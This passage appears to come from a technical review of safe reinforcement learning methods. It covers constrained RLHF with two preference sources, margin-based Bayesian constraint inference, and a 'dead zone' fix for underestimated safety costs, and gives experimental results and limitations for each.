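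Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, fit separate rewards, r₁ and r₂, to two sources of preferences, and maximise r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ above a floor. The sources can be two groups of people, such as the general public and a group that needs protection, or two criteria, such as helpfulness and safety. If r₂ gives two responses scores of 0 and 1, scores of 10 and 11 would fit the same comparisons equally well. A policy that chooses between these responses can never meet a floor of 5 under the first scores, but always meets it under the second.

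Someone therefore has to calibrate the floor using information from outside the comparisons. One alternative is to require a minimum improvement over the original model, since an added constant cancels out when taking the difference. This is a different requirement, though, and a weak one if the original model treated the protected group badly.

With a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy has the same exponential form as in direct preference optimisation, with r₁ + λr₂ as the reward, so only the number λ remains to be found. Latham and Moharrami prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the floor, given the errors in the fitted rewards. They also offer a cautious version that raises the floor by the possible error. When this version returns a policy, it meets the true floor with high probability. The guarantee assumes that each reward is a weighted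 sum of known features, and it applies to the average over prompts, so it does not protect individual users.

They tried the method on about 74,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, this time maximising safety with a floor on helpfulness. They set the floor 70% of the way from the original policy's helpfulness to the highest attainable. The new policy's helpfulness almost exactly matched this floor, and its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. But the policy only chose between two recorded responses to each prompt, and the scores came from the same fitted rewards it was trained to maximise. The test therefore shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't establish whether people would find the chosen responses safer.

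### How bad a violation is

Knowing that one trajectory is less safe than another doesn't show whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) gives the example of a grid with good squares, bad squares and squares that are slightly worse than bad. Even a complete set of comparisons gives only the order. In principle, the frequency of mistakes would reveal how much worse one option is than another, but here each pair gets one answer and none of the answers conflict.

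Like most methods that infer constraints from demonstrations, this one assumes that the observer knows the task reward. For each feature, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample a yes-or-no indicator of whether the feature is constrained and a penalty weight that applies if it is. The method separates safety from the task, but it doesn't distinguish banned features from penalized ones, because even a feature marked as constrained has a finite penalty.

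To reduce the work, a person sorts demonstrations into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and every pair from different groups counts as a comparison. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, that gives 10,800 comparisons. The person also says how the gaps between the groups compare in size. The program then subtracts a margin m from the preferred trajectory's side of the Bradley–Terry formula:

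P(τ₁ over τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(r₁ − r₂) − m))),

where r₁ and r₂ are average rewards per step. With β = 1 and no margin, a reward difference of 2 gives the recorded answer a probability of 88%. With a margin of 3, it takes a difference of 5, so the fit pushes the groups further apart. The program tries different margins until the gaps between the groups have the proportions that the person described.

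In one simulation, entering one region carried a penalty of 10 and entering another a penalty of 100. Without margins, the method found both constraints but underestimated the severe one, and adding margins improved that estimate considerably. On the half-cheetah and the ant, the method located a boundary with mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 70 and 103 for the method of Gaurav and colleagues, and ran six to seven times as fast. The comparison is uneven because it learned from 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, while the other method had 200 good ones. Producing bad demonstrations is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a road. The proportions stated in the two-region simulation also matched the true rewards, and a person's estimate might be much less accurate.

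In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also take the task reward as given. People say which of two trajectories is safer and label each one safe or unsafe, as in Safe RLHF. Li, Ruan and Geng found that a cost model fitted in the ordinary way underestimates the average cost. Accidents tend to cascade (a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another), so a few trajectories have enormous costs. Suppose nine trajectories have costs 1 below the limit and a tenth has a cost 20 above it, so that the average is 1.1 above. A fitted model that is right about the nine but puts the tenth only 3 above gets every comparison and label right, but its average is 0.6 below the limit, so the policy looks safe.

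Their remedy is a "dead zone" above the limit. They fit the costs so that unsafe trajectories exceed a positive number δ instead of zero, which stretches the upper end of the distribution. The table shows the true costs of policies trained on three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Ordinary Bradley–Terry cost | With a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
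| Pushing a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The dead zone reduced reward only slightly on the first and last tasks, but by about a fifth on the second. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, the method won 82% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 77% for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness also improved slightly.

The right size for the dead zone, δ, is hard to know. On these tasks a δ of 1 worked best, 0.1 was too small and 2 made the policies too cautious, but Li and colleagues could judge this only because the simulator supplied the true costs. During training, their program collects some new labels and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. This assumes the labels are correct. Even correct labels don't record how severe a violation was, so the program would adjust δ the same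 way whether one trip in ten ended in a scrape or in a fatal crash.
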